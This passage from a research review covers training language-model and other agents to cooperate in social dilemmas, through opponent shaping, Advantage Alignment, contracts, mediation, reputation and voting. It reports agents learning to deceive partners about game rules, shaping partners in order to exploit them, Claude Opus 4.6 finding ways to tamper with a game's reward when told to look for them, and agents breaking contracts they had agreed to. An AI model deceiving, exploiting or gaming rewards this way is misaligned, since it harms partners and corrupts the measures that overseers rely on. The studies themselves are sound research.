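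The models' initial cooperative habits therefore delayed the result at most. The earlier record for small networks is a little more mixed. Piche and colleagues cite 1996 experiments by Sandholm and Crites as evidence that naive learners settle on constant defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, while Cao and colleagues cite the same work to support the claim that learners can reach cooperation under the right conditions.

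The fixed number of rounds could partly explain the defection. Every game lasted ten rounds, so agents could have learned to defect in the last round, and then in progressively earlier ones. This is unlikely to be the main cause, since a different algorithm, Advantage Alignment, usually produced cooperation in games of the same length.

More surprisingly, the greedy agents in Trust-and-Split kept telling each other the truth about their hands, and then both claimed every coin. If the partner is going to claim 10 coins anyway, an agent's message doesn't affect its reward, so training doesn't push the messages to change. The models probably stayed honest because they were honest to begin with. The selfish agents in Cao and colleagues' study started with meaningless symbols, which stayed meaningless for the same reason.

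Telling the truth also earned the greedy agents no more than saying nothing would have. If neither player knows which hand wins, a coin is worth 5.5 points on average to whoever gets it, so any division of all 10 coins gives the pair 55 points, or 27.5 each on average. The greedy agents earned the same amount.

### Learning to lie to a partner that listens

Messages start to matter to a selfish agent when its partner acts on them. Suppose the agent lies about its hand, and a cooperative partner with the winning hand believes it has lost. The partner claims no coins, so the agent gets all 10. They are worth only 10 points to the agent, but it would get just 5 by admitting its hand and claiming everything. The partner gets nothing instead of 100 points.

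Piche and colleagues tested this by training a Qwen 2.5 7B agent against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial OpenAI model with fixed parameters. At first the Qwen agent did badly because it was still learning how to play. After about 150 training steps it began to take advantage of GPT-5 nano, and the gap between their scores then widened steadily. Naive MARL assumes that the partner is fixed, which was true here, so the algorithm worked as intended by finding whatever earns the most from that partner.

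Part of what the agent learned was to sometimes misstate which hand beats which, for example by saying that scissors beats rock, and to claim the larger share on that basis. GPT-5 nano went along with it. This is an odd lie, because GPT-5 nano could have caught it without any private information, whereas it could not have checked a lie about the agent's own hand until the end of the round, after the split. The agent need not have planned any of this, since reinforcement learning makes any sentence more likely if high rewards tend to follow it, whether or not the sentence is true.

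The experiment with GPT-5 nano was a single training run, because access to the model was slow and expensive, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. Three runs against GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model set to reason only briefly, provide somewhat better evidence. Agents trained against it learned the same trick. In one game where an agent lied, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning covered the arithmetic of the split but not the possibility that its partner was deceiving it.

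## Which training methods produce cooperation that resists exploitation?

A training method for social dilemmas has to prevent both mutual defection between copies of an agent and exploitation by selfish partners. An agent that always cooperates does well with its copies but can be exploited, while one that always defects is safe but earns little. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat does well on both counts because it cooperates with its copies and loses only the first round to a constant defector. With the most successful training methods, agents learn a similar strategy without anyone programming it in.

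### Changing the reward

The simplest remedy is to reward each agent for the sum of all the players' payoffs. In Trust-and-Split, the coin-sharing game, agents trained this way scored almost the maximum when they played copies of themselves. Piche and colleagues also paired these cooperators with greedy agents trained only on their own reward. The cooperators earned 17.5 points a round and the greedy agents 50.6. Two greedy agents playing each other earn 27.5 each, so the cooperators would have done better by being greedy too.

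The summed reward gives an agent almost no reason to retaliate. Suppose a partner that claims all ten coins every round has the winning hand. If the cooperator claims none, the partner gets 100 points and the sum is 100. If the cooperator also claims all ten, each gets five coins, worth 50 points to the partner and 5 to the cooperator, and the sum is 55. Retaliating therefore lowers the cooperator's reward by 45 points, however badly the partner has behaved. It could still raise the reward overall if it made the partner more generous later, but during training the partner is a copy that already cooperates, so the agent never learns this.

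In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) found the same weakness in small neural networks that divided items without exchanging messages. Agents trained on summed rewards did well with each other but never learned to stop cooperating with selfish learners that exploited them.

Another option is to make agents dislike unequal payoffs. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Inequity Aversion Improves Cooperation in Intertemporal Social Dilemmas* by reducing an agent's reward whenever it gets more or less than the others. If an agent in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 loses 0.6 points for every point by which it is ahead, exploiting a cooperator brings 5 − 0.6 × 5 = 2, less than the 3 for mutual cooperation. Against a defector, the agent gets 1 for defecting and at most 0 for cooperating, so unlike an agent rewarded for the sum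 of both payoffs, it has a reason to defend itself.

However, the penalty turns the game into a stag hunt, where cooperating is better only if the partner cooperates more than half the time. Two learners that start out distrustful will still end up defecting. An agent trained only with cooperative copies of itself may also never learn the defence that its reward would favour.

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for influencing each other's actions. The algorithm estimates what a second agent would have done if the first agent had acted differently, and gives the first agent a larger reward the more its action changed the second agent's behavior. This improved coordination in social dilemmas that unfold over many steps. But a threat that makes a partner give in can earn as much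 of this reward as a useful signal.

All of these methods change the agent's goal, but a developer whose agent works for one customer may not want it to care about everyone else's payoffs. Opponent shaping keeps the agent's reward selfish but accounts for how its behaviour changes what its partner learns.

### Anticipating a partner's next lesson

Foerster, Chen and colleagues introduced the idea in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), usually shortened to LOLA. Where a naive learner tries to improve its payoff against its partner's current policy, a LOLA agent does so against the policy its partner will have after one more step of learning. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' parameters and V₁ is the first agent's average payoff, LOLA maximises

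V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the step that a naive partner would take to raise its own payoff. That step depends on θ₁, because what the partner learns depends on how the first agent behaves. LOLA includes this dependence when it calculates the gradient.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA favours defection even more strongly than naive learning does. Anticipating how a naive partner will learn does not help there, because generosity only makes that partner abandon cooperation faster.

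Repetition changes this, because the agent can make its cooperation depend on what the partner did. Suppose both cooperate nearly all the time, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent widens by 10 percentage points the gap between how often it cooperates after the partner cooperates and after the partner defects. Each act of cooperation by the partner is then worth about 0.27 points more to the partner (3 × 0.9 × 0.1), so the partner's next learning step moves further towards cooperation. A naive learner ignores this benefit. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) describes how LOLA agents, which take it into account, learned tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

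LOLA has serious practical drawbacks. An agent using it needs to know its partner's rewards, and needs either the partner's parameters or a model of its policy. It also assumes that the partner is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. The computation also grows with the square of the number of parameters, which is 49 quintillion for a language model with 7 billion parameters.

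Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) avoided some of these problems in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (M-FOS) by treating the whole learning process as a larger game. In each move of this game, the agent chooses a policy for an entire episode. The partner learns between episodes, and the agent's score is its total reward over many episodes. The agent learns by trial and error which sequences of policies change the partner's behavior in ways that increase that total, so researchers don't have to specify how the partner learns.

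A training method that benefits an agent may harm its partner. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, reran M-FOS in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. M-FOS scored 3.88 points a round against a naive learner, which scored 1.08. Mutual cooperation gives each player only 3, so M-FOS must have taught its partner to cooperate and then exploited it. Two M-FOS agents scored about 2.99 each, but only after training on a schedule that paired them with each other more and more often.

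### How Advantage Alignment works

Duque and colleagues found a way to shape a partner with much less computation, using a standard quantity in reinforcement learning called the advantage. An action's advantage for a player is how much more total reward, now and later, that player can expect after the action than it gets on average from the same situation.

Advantage Alignment assumes that the partner is more likely to choose actions that pay it well in the long run. If the partner has done something that helped the agent, the agent can encourage a repeat by making sure that the partner does well afterwards. If the partner has done something harmful, the agent can discourage it by making the partner do badly. The update therefore multiplies how well the agent has done recently by how much its current action helps the partner. In round t, the weight on the agent's action is

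Aₜ + β × δ × Bₜ × (δAₜ₋₁ + δ²Aₜ₋₂ + …),

where A is the agent's advantage, B is the partner's, δ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the shaping. Training makes the action more likely if the weight is positive and less likely if it is negative. With β at zero, this is ordinary selfish learning.

Suppose δ is 0.9, β is 1 and there has been one earlier round. Cooperating now costs the agent 1 and gives the partner 2. If the agent's advantage in the earlier round was +2, the bracket is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the weight on cooperating is −1 + 0.9 × 2 × 1.8 = +2.24. If the earlier advantage was −2, the weight is −1 − 3.24 = −4.24. If defecting has the opposite effects on both players, the four cases are:

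| Agent's earlier advantage | Weight on cooperating | Weight on defecting |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | +2.24 | −2.24 |
| −2 | −4.24 | +4.24 |

The agent learns to cooperate after things have gone well and to defect after they have gone badly, much as tit-for-tat does. A selfish learner without the extra term would have weights of −1 and +1 in both rows. In this example, cooperation becomes more likely only if the earlier advantage is above about 0.62, so a small positive advantage isn't enough.

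The extra term is zero in the first round because there are no earlier rounds. An agent learns to cooperate in that round only because doing so raises its own later rewards once its partner reciprocates.

Duque and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, LOLA's update also reduces to products of the two players' advantages, so its computationally intensive look-ahead is not essential. In 16-round prisoner's dilemmas, small networks trained with Advantage Alignment learned a policy close to tit-for-tat. When dividing items, they cooperated with copies of themselves and did not let a constant defector exploit them.

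Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the prisoner's dilemma result. That experiment had no released code, so they rebuilt the method, and none of their six runs passed. Their reconstruction may have differed from the original in an important way, but the failure suggests at least that the method is sensitive to details. Piche and colleagues got the method to work in the prisoner's dilemma with language models, though their team includes several of the people who invented it.

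### Results with language models

Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment to train Qwen 2.5 7B on three games, with eight training runs per game. On average, the agent played half of its training matches against an earlier version of itself and the rest against a copy of its current version. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with each other and with agents that always cooperated. Against an agent that always defected, they lost the first round and then defected too.

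The other two games involve dividing items, without messages in Split No-Comm and with them in Trust-and-Split. The table gives the average points per round, with the score of the agent named first coming first:

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Aligned and aligned | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Aligned and greedy | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
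| Aligned and always cooperative | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Always cooperative and greedy | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |

The main achievement, shown in the third row, is that a greedy partner gained only a few points over an agent trained with Advantage Alignment, compared with more than 30 over an unconditional cooperator. Less attractively, the fourth row shows that the Advantage Alignment agents took more than their share from partners that never retaliated. This isn't surprising, because the agents' objective was still selfish.

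In Split No-Comm, two aligned agents reached about 86% of the highest possible joint score. Greedy agents already reach about 65%, so the training closed roughly 60% of the gap between greedy agents and the maximum. It closed a similar share in Trust-and-Split.

The averages also include complete failures, since two of the eight runs in each of these two games ended in greedy play. If the failed runs in Trust-and-Split scored 27.5, the six successful ones must have averaged about 46 out of 50. In the failed runs, the agents' language also deteriorated, and they often stopped following the required answer format. A developer could test for such runs and discard them, but would still have to pay for them, and one run of Trust-and-Split took about 48 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

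To see which parts of the method mattered, Piche and colleagues removed them one at a time, with three runs for each version:

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without earlier versions as partners | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without comparison to games with the same hands or items | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the shaping term (β = 0) | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

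The shaping term was necessary in every game, while the other two parts mattered in one game each. Comparing games with the same hands helps in Trust-and-Split because an agent dealt the winning hand can earn 100 points in a round by luck. The comparison removes this effect from the agent's measured advantage.

A simpler alternative to training is to tell a model to play tit-for-tat. Piche and colleagues tried this with prompts that spelled out what counted as cooperation in each game. The model did roughly as instructed in the prisoner's dilemma but did not cooperate reliably in the other two games.

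### Resistance to agents that train against it

A greedy agent with a fixed policy is an easy test because it does not look for weaknesses. Piche and colleagues therefore used ordinary selfish reinforcement learning to train new agents against fixed aligned agents in Trust-and-Split. The same procedure had taught agents to deceive GPT-OSS-120B, but against the aligned agents it taught them to cooperate, because the aligned agents reciprocated and so cooperation earned the most.

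This is good evidence that the aligned agents resist exploitation, but not a guarantee, because the attackers used one learning algorithm and had limited training time. A different attacker might find a lie that the aligned agents don't recognise. GPT-OSS-120B was set to reason only briefly, so the comparison does not show that a small trained model is harder to fool than a large one that reasons for longer.

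It is also unclear how well the method works on other models. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to Olmo3 7B without tuning them for that model, all three runs broke down after roughly 400 steps and the model began producing malformed text.

Competing companies would face another obstacle. The update requires the partner's advantages, so the developer needs the partner's rewards during training, though the finished agent doesn't. A developer can easily get these rewards when training copies of an agent in a simulated game, but a rival firm is unlikely to disclose what its agent is rewarded for.

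*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) proposes an agent that predicts how its partner will respond to each possible action. The agent then estimates the partner's payoff as what it would earn itself in the partner's place. A cooperative policy adds this estimate to the agent's own expected payoff, and a hostile one subtracts it.

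Consider a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs and equal weights. Under the cooperative policy, if the partner is expected to cooperate, cooperating scores 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting scores 5 + 0 = 5. If the partner is expected to defect, cooperating still scores more, at 0 + 5 = 5 against 1 + 1 = 2. The cooperative policy alone is therefore as exploitable as one trained on summed rewards. The agent avoids this by monitoring its partner's behaviour and switching to the hostile policy when the partner does not return cooperation. Morri and colleagues report that a single such agent, by switching at the right times, can lead standard learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected. But the estimate depends on the two players facing similar games, so it may not suit a buyer and a seller.

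### Training with varied partners

Cooperation can also emerge from ordinary selfish learning if the partners are varied enough. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) trained small networks on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. The partner was another learning agent in half of the games and a simple rule in the rest. Each rule had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents did not know which kind of partner they had. They learned to cooperate with each other under both algorithms tested, although neither algorithm took account of how partners learn.

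The explanation depends on extortion, which William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extortionate strategy makes cooperation the partner's best response but keeps most of the gain. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for example, a player can cooperate with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being exploited, 7/26 after exploiting its partner, and never after mutual defection. A partner that always cooperates then averages 1.91 points, more than the 1 point from mutual defection, while the extortionist averages 3.73.

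Weis and colleagues built up the process in stages:

1. They trained an agent only against the random rules. It learned to work out during a game what kind of partner it had and to adjust its play accordingly.
2. They fixed that agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, because a partner that adapts to whatever it meets can be pushed into cooperating on unfair terms.
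3. They let two extortionists train against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within single games and then, as their parameters changed, from one game to the next.

In the full experiment, these stages happen together. The random partners keep the agents adaptable, which lets each agent put pressure on the other.

Two further experiments support this account. The agents ended up defecting when Weis and colleagues removed the random partners, and also when they told the agents at the start whom they faced. An agent that already knows its partner doesn't have to learn from the partner's behaviour, so threats and concessions during the game have less effect on it.

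The third stage was less reliable with the standard advantage actor-critic algorithm, one of the two used. Some of its runs moved towards cooperation and then fell back to mutual defection. The adaptable agent from the first stage was exploitable, which is how the mechanism starts. It is also uncertain whether the final agents resist exploitation, because the experiments did not include an attacker trained against them.

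Weis and colleagues suggest that the same process could work in language models, which already adapt to what they read and learn from very varied text. This remains a conjecture because their agents were small networks that exchanged no words. The results of Piche and colleagues suggest that the kind of variety matters. Without the shaping term, their language models became greedy even when half of their partners were earlier versions of themselves, which are probably much more alike than randomly chosen rules are.

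### Policies written as programs

A language model can also write a policy as a program instead of learning it through reinforcement. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to write Python code for ten agents in two video games. One was Gathering, the game of apples and beams that Leibo and colleagues used. The other was Cleanup, a public goods game from Hughes and colleagues in which apples grow only while a nearby river is clean. An agent loses 1 point for clearing waste and gains 1 point for each apple it collects.

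All ten agents ran the same program. After each trial, the language model saw its code and the average reward, and revised the code three times. In some runs it also saw measures of the group's efficiency, how equally the agents shared the rewards, how long the apples lasted and how rarely agents knocked each other out of the game. The table gives the total reward of the ten agents per step:

| Game and model | First attempt | Revised with reward only | Revised with all measures |
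|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering, Claude | 1.85 | 3.47 | 3.53 |
| Gathering, Gemini | 3.71 | 4.58 | 4.59 |
| Cleanup, Claude | −1.01 | 1.14 | 1.37 |
| Cleanup, Gemini | 0.45 | 1.79 | 2.75 |

A simple reinforcement learner scored 0.77 in Gathering and −0.16 in Cleanup. The programs scored much higher, but they had access to the full game state and ready-made pathfinding functions.

The extra measures helped most in Cleanup, where the average reward can be equally low for opposite reasons. If too few agents clean, the apples stop growing, and if too many do, they waste points on cleaning. The extra measures distinguish these cases because apples run out early when too few agents clean, while too much cleaning creates inequality between cleaners and collectors. With this information, the models wrote programs that sent more agents to clean when the river was dirtier. The size of the benefit is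 uncertain because each average comes from three independent runs and the ranges for Gemini in Cleanup overlapped.

These programs solve the group's problem by removing the conflict between its members. When every agent runs the same code, raising the average reward also raises the total, so code that free-rides has no advantage. The group also never included an outsider. A program that sends agents to clean whenever the river is dirty would probably keep cleaning for a newcomer that only collected apples, much as the summed-reward agents kept giving coins to a greedy partner.

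Even when scores are good, reading the code is necessary to check whether it contains a response to free-riders. In a separate test, Gallego told Claude Opus 4.6 to look for ways to cheat, and the model found five ways to tamper with the game. Some raised the reward by up to 59 times while improving the social measures.

### Larger groups

Nearly all the evidence on resisting exploitation comes from two-player games, partly because they take fewer resources to run and partly because reciprocity is simpler with two players. Morri and colleagues restricted their method to two players because the agent then knows who defected and whom to punish.

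The version of Advantage Alignment for larger groups in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) could lead an agent to punish a whole group because one member exploited it. The method multiplies each other player's current advantage by the same number, which reflects the agent's own recent record, and adds up the results. If one partner has exploited the agent, that number can become negative, and the update then favours actions that hurt the innocent partners too.

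Duque and colleagues tested their agent in a seven-player game in which apples grow back only if others remain nearby. Five copies of the trained agent shared the apples with two agents that overharvested. The copies kept more of the bushes alive than agents trained by ordinary methods, and scored 1.63 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a heavily trained baseline scores 1. None of the other methods averaged more than 0.94. These figures are for the best of ten runs, so a typical run would probably score lower.

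Agents can also learn whom to trust. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) had ten agents play a donation game, in which a player can give up some of its own reward to increase another's by more. The agents judged each other by direct experience and gossip, and they cooperated more than agents trained with LOLA or another shaping method. Removing either source reduced cooperation. Reputation helps with assigning blame because it attaches to one player rather than the whole group.

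### Shaping for exploitation

A method that changes what others learn can benefit the agent at their expense. Lee and colleagues went beyond M-FOS by training a network to act as the learning rule itself. After each 20-round match of the prisoner's dilemma, the network took the record of play as input and adjusted the agent's policy for the next match. They trained the network to maximise the agent's own payoff over many matches, without specifying how the agent should treat its partner.

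When the agent played a naive learner, both began by cooperating about half the time. By the end of 50 matches, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and the agent in only 16.4%. Over the series, the agent averaged 3.96 points a round and the naive learner 0.90, which is less than it would have earned by always defecting. Changes in the agent's policy led the naive learner to cooperate. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with the agent's policy frozen after the first match, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds.

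Opponent shaping also works on language models. According to Piche and colleagues, Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, steered other language models into outcomes that the trained agents could exploit. Shaping can also extend to a partner's beliefs. In *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) designed a method for games with secret roles that lets an agent account for how its actions will change what others believe about its role. Depending on the rewards, the agent may learn to reveal its role to allies or hide it from opponents.

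Two copies of Lee and colleagues' agent cooperated with each other in 99.8% of rounds by the end. A developer who tested the agent only against itself would see almost perfect cooperation, but not what the agent does to a naive learner.

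## Which rules make agents' promises worth believing?

No developer controls how others train their agents. But a platform or a court can change the rules so that even selfish agents do better by keeping a promise than by breaking it.

### Putting a price on defection

Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and suppose both players sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other x points. If both defect, the payments cancel out. When the partner cooperates, defecting earns 5 − x and cooperating earns 3, so cooperating is better if x is above 2. When the partner defects, cooperating earns x and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better if x is above 1. Any payment above 2 therefore makes cooperation the best choice whatever the partner does. With a payment of 2.5, a player gets:

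| Own choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 2.5 |
| Defect | 2.5 | 1 |

A payment between 1 and 2 only turns the game into snowdrift, where each player wants to be the one who defects.

Selfish players have a reason to sign, since they get 3 points each with the contract and 1 each without it. If both then cooperate, neither transfers any points to the other.

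Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, added contracts of this kind to multi-agent reinforcement learning. One agent proposes a contract and any other can veto it. If all accept, the environment transfers reward between them as the contract specifies, but every agent remains free to choose any action. They proved that if the agents can observe everything and the proposer has a rich enough choice of contracts, every equilibrium that doesn't rest on empty threats maximises collective welfare.

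Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts in five games with two, four and eight agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the maximum total reward at every group size, while agents that could only give each other gifts did not. In Cleanup, an agent could offer others up to 0.2 points for each piece of waste they removed from the river. With four or eight agents, ordinary training often settled on poor contracts, probably because an agent can't judge a contract until everyone has learned how to act under it. The researchers therefore trained the agents under random contracts first, then froze their behaviour and taught them which contracts to propose and accept. In almost all the more complex games, this did at least as well as a single controller running all the agents.

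Payments can also lead agents to accept agreements they would otherwise reject. In one game, an ambulance stuck behind slower cars loses 100 points per step, while each car loses 1. The drivers gain nothing by promising to give way, but the ambulance can afford to pay them to do so.

A contract needs an enforcer and some way to tell who broke the terms. The researchers also wrote the contract templates, such as one that fines agents for picking an apple with few other apples nearby, so they had already worked out which behaviour was harmful.

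The proposer can abuse its position by keeping nearly all of the gain. In the example above, it could add a signing fee of just under 2. The proposer would then end up with almost 5, and the other player with slightly more than 1, which is barely better than refusing. Limiting the payments makes the split fairer but can reduce collective welfare. Letting several agents make proposals can break the guarantee, because an agent may use its own contract to improve what it would get by rejecting the next one.

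In these experiments, payments were automatic, so nobody could break a contract. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tested language agents that negotiated contracts in ordinary language and could then ignore them. The agents broke the contracts when it suited them. The contracts they negotiated were also less valuable than those of a simple program that made concessions, and failed to provide for different circumstances. Prompts that prohibited breaches or mentioned future dealings made breaches rarer, but often left the agents substantially worse off.

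To enforce an agreement, an outside authority has to know what the agents agreed to. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) therefore compares contracts in formal notation with contracts in plain language. A formal contract is easier to check, but agents may find it harder to express everything they mean in formal notation.

### Four rules compared

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts with three other rules, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Every model was told to maximise its own points, and the models played in every possible combination.

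Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, players changed partners every round but could see a new partner's record. Under mediation, a player could let a program with a published plan choose for it.

A typical mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects for a player who delegates alone. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player whose partner delegates gets 3 by delegating and at most 1 by refusing. If the partner doesn't delegate, the mediator defects, as a selfish player would do anyway. Delegating is therefore never worse than choosing for oneself. The players need no payments, but they must trust the mediator to follow its plan. *Conditional Recall* (2025) warns that whoever runs such a scheme may have interests of its own, as an auctioneer does.

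For mediation and contracts, each agent drafted a proposal and the group voted on which to use. Agents could still refuse to delegate to the winning mediator or to sign the winning contract. The games were a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5, a trust game (one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns) and the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each gain by slightly undercutting the other. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 the payoff when everyone cooperates:

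| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 7.2 |
| Reputation, extended record | 36 | 2 | 43 | 10 | 22.7 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41 | 4 | 67 | 17 | 32.1 |
| Repetition | 77 | 36 | 89 | 33 | 58.7 |
| Mediation | 83 | 67 | 81 | 47 | 69.5 |
| Contracts | 84 | 71 | 78 | 88 | 80.1 |

Repetition and mediation worked worst in the public goods game, but contracts worked best there. The number of players can explain both results. In a group, withdrawing cooperation to punish one player also hurts the players who cooperated, and a mediator that requires everyone to delegate fails if one player refuses. GPT-4o and Qwen often didn't delegate, and at least one of them was in 56% of the two-player line-ups and 70% of the three-player ones. But a contract can charge only the player who kept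 its money. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good for a player as free-riding, whatever the others did.

An agent that signs contracts too readily can apparently end up worse off. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody contributed, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. The margins of error are wide (0.62 and 0.29) because each line-up played only three times, so a few lopsided contracts may account for the gap.

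Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models earned the most. Without any rule, the average fell from 7% to 2% of the possible gain as users left the more cooperative GPT-4o. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose to at least 99%. The calculation uses the payoffs of six fixed models, so it doesn't cover agents that learn to look for loopholes.

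The comparison leaves out cheap talk on the grounds that defection remains the better choice in a single round whatever the agents say. How much a contract adds to cheap talk is therefore unknown.

### Reputation among strangers

A reputation can make cooperation worthwhile even when the same two players never meet again. In the donation game of *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), the recipient can never reciprocate. If a donation takes 1 point from the donor and gives the recipient 3, a selfish agent should donate only if doing so raises its own chance of receiving a later donation by more than a third. The agents in that study gossiped publicly about who had donated. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), this gossip could sustain cooperation when each agent read the others' messages before acting.

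In Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, reputation was the weakest rule, and a longer record made it weaker. In theory, the extra information should help. An agent that defects against a known cheat looks like a cheat itself if the record shows only its own moves, and adding the other agent's history can correct that impression. The models may have handled the long histories badly.

They also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because partners lacked a record only in the first round, before anyone had defected. Still, if agents treat newcomers better than partners with good records, an agent that cheats does best by returning under a new name.

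Reputation therefore works only if identities are hard to replace, reports are accurate, and agents care about later rounds. A platform could make new identities hard to obtain or treat newcomers with suspicion, but either measure also burdens honest newcomers. Agents could also spread false gossip about a rival. *The Reciprocity Gradient* notes that even without lies, some well-known reputation rules become unstable once agents have seen different things and disagree about who deserves a good reputation.

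### Paying to punish

Players can also fine each other without a contract. A contractual payment goes to the other player, so the group loses nothing, but with peer punishment both the punisher and the punished player lose. In Madmoun and Lahlou's game, where talk seemed to lower payoffs, each punishment cost the group four tokens in total.

In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) tried to make punishment less wasteful. Each agent trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would most reduce its own reward. The agent treats an action as a defection if the network rates it as more harmful than average, and the fine grows with the rating. The agent punishes every defection at first, then punishes less often if its fines have failed to reduce defections.

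In a public goods game where five players have 1 token each and the multiplier is 3, a contributor gets back 0.6 of its token and loses 0.4. Contributing is therefore the better choice if the four others each fine a free-rider more than 0.1. In the experiments, all agents learned to contribute when each fine was at least 0.3, even if imposing it cost the punisher as much as 1.4. With a fine of 0.2, they did so only when the cost was 0.4 or less.

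In four more complex games, the method achieved higher collective rewards than the alternatives, including LOLA. These figures exclude fines and the points agents lose by imposing them. Adjusting the frequency of punishment made almost no difference when the agents played copies of themselves. In a foraging game with 12 agents, the total was 439.3 with the adjustment and 438.8 without it. The copies had learned not to defect, so fines were rare. The adjustment saved points against a program that always defected, since the agent eventually stopped wasting fines on it. But this also means a defector can escape punishment by ignoring the fines until they stop.

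A more basic problem is that punishing helps everyone but leaves the punisher worse off, so a selfish agent would rather leave it to others. In this method, agents can't make that choice because a formula imposes the fines and learning changes only their other actions. But a developer could remove the formula from its own agent and still benefit from the fines that other agents impose.

The network also classifies any action that hurts the punisher as a defection, regardless of how the action affects others. A seller with such a network would punish a rival for cutting prices.

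### Norms by vote

If a group agrees on what counts as taking too much, its members are less likely to punish one another for the wrong things. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had language agents set such norms for a shared fishery. The agents weren't told how effort turned into fish or how the stock grew back. In each round they chose how hard to fish, consumed a fixed amount of food and could punish another agent at a loss to themselves. Each then proposed a rule in plain language, and the group voted. The winning rule appeared in every agent's prompt for the next round. Agents could also see how well some of the others were doing and imitate them. A run ended when the stock collapsed, when the first agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

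Gupta and colleagues tested voting and imitation by removing one or both, using DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. Groups with neither lasted 16.2 rounds on average, groups with only imitation 17.6 and groups with only voting 27.1. When the agents started with selfish attitudes, groups with only voting lasted 38.2 rounds, longer than groups with both. Imitation can do harm when agents start out selfish because the one with the biggest catch looks the most successful until the fish run out.

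Voting alone did not help every model. GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds with it, while groups of the other two models averaged 32.3. Agreement also had risks, because when fish were plentiful, groups of smaller models that started from norms such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" sometimes caught too little and starved.

A vote takes only two short prompts per agent per round, far less than a long discussion. The list of voters has to be fixed, since otherwise an owner could win every vote by adding copies of its agent. A majority could also pass a rule that favors its own members. It is unclear how much punishment contributed, because Gupta and colleagues tried removing it only with simple programmed agents, whose cooperation then collapsed faster.

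### A partner that thinks alike

The rules so far all attach some consequence to defecting. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) attached none in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*. They only told each model how similar its partner's decision-making was to its own, for example 70%.

Suppose the partner makes the same choice as the player with probability s, and otherwise defects. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating earns 3s on average, while defecting earns 1 because the partner then defects either way. Cooperating is better if s is above one third. If the partner would otherwise cooperate, cooperating always earns 3 and defecting earns 5 − 4s on average, so s has to be above one half. The discount factor has the same threshold under grim trigger, where the incentive to cooperate comes from the partner's threat to defect in later rounds instead of its tendency to make the same choice.

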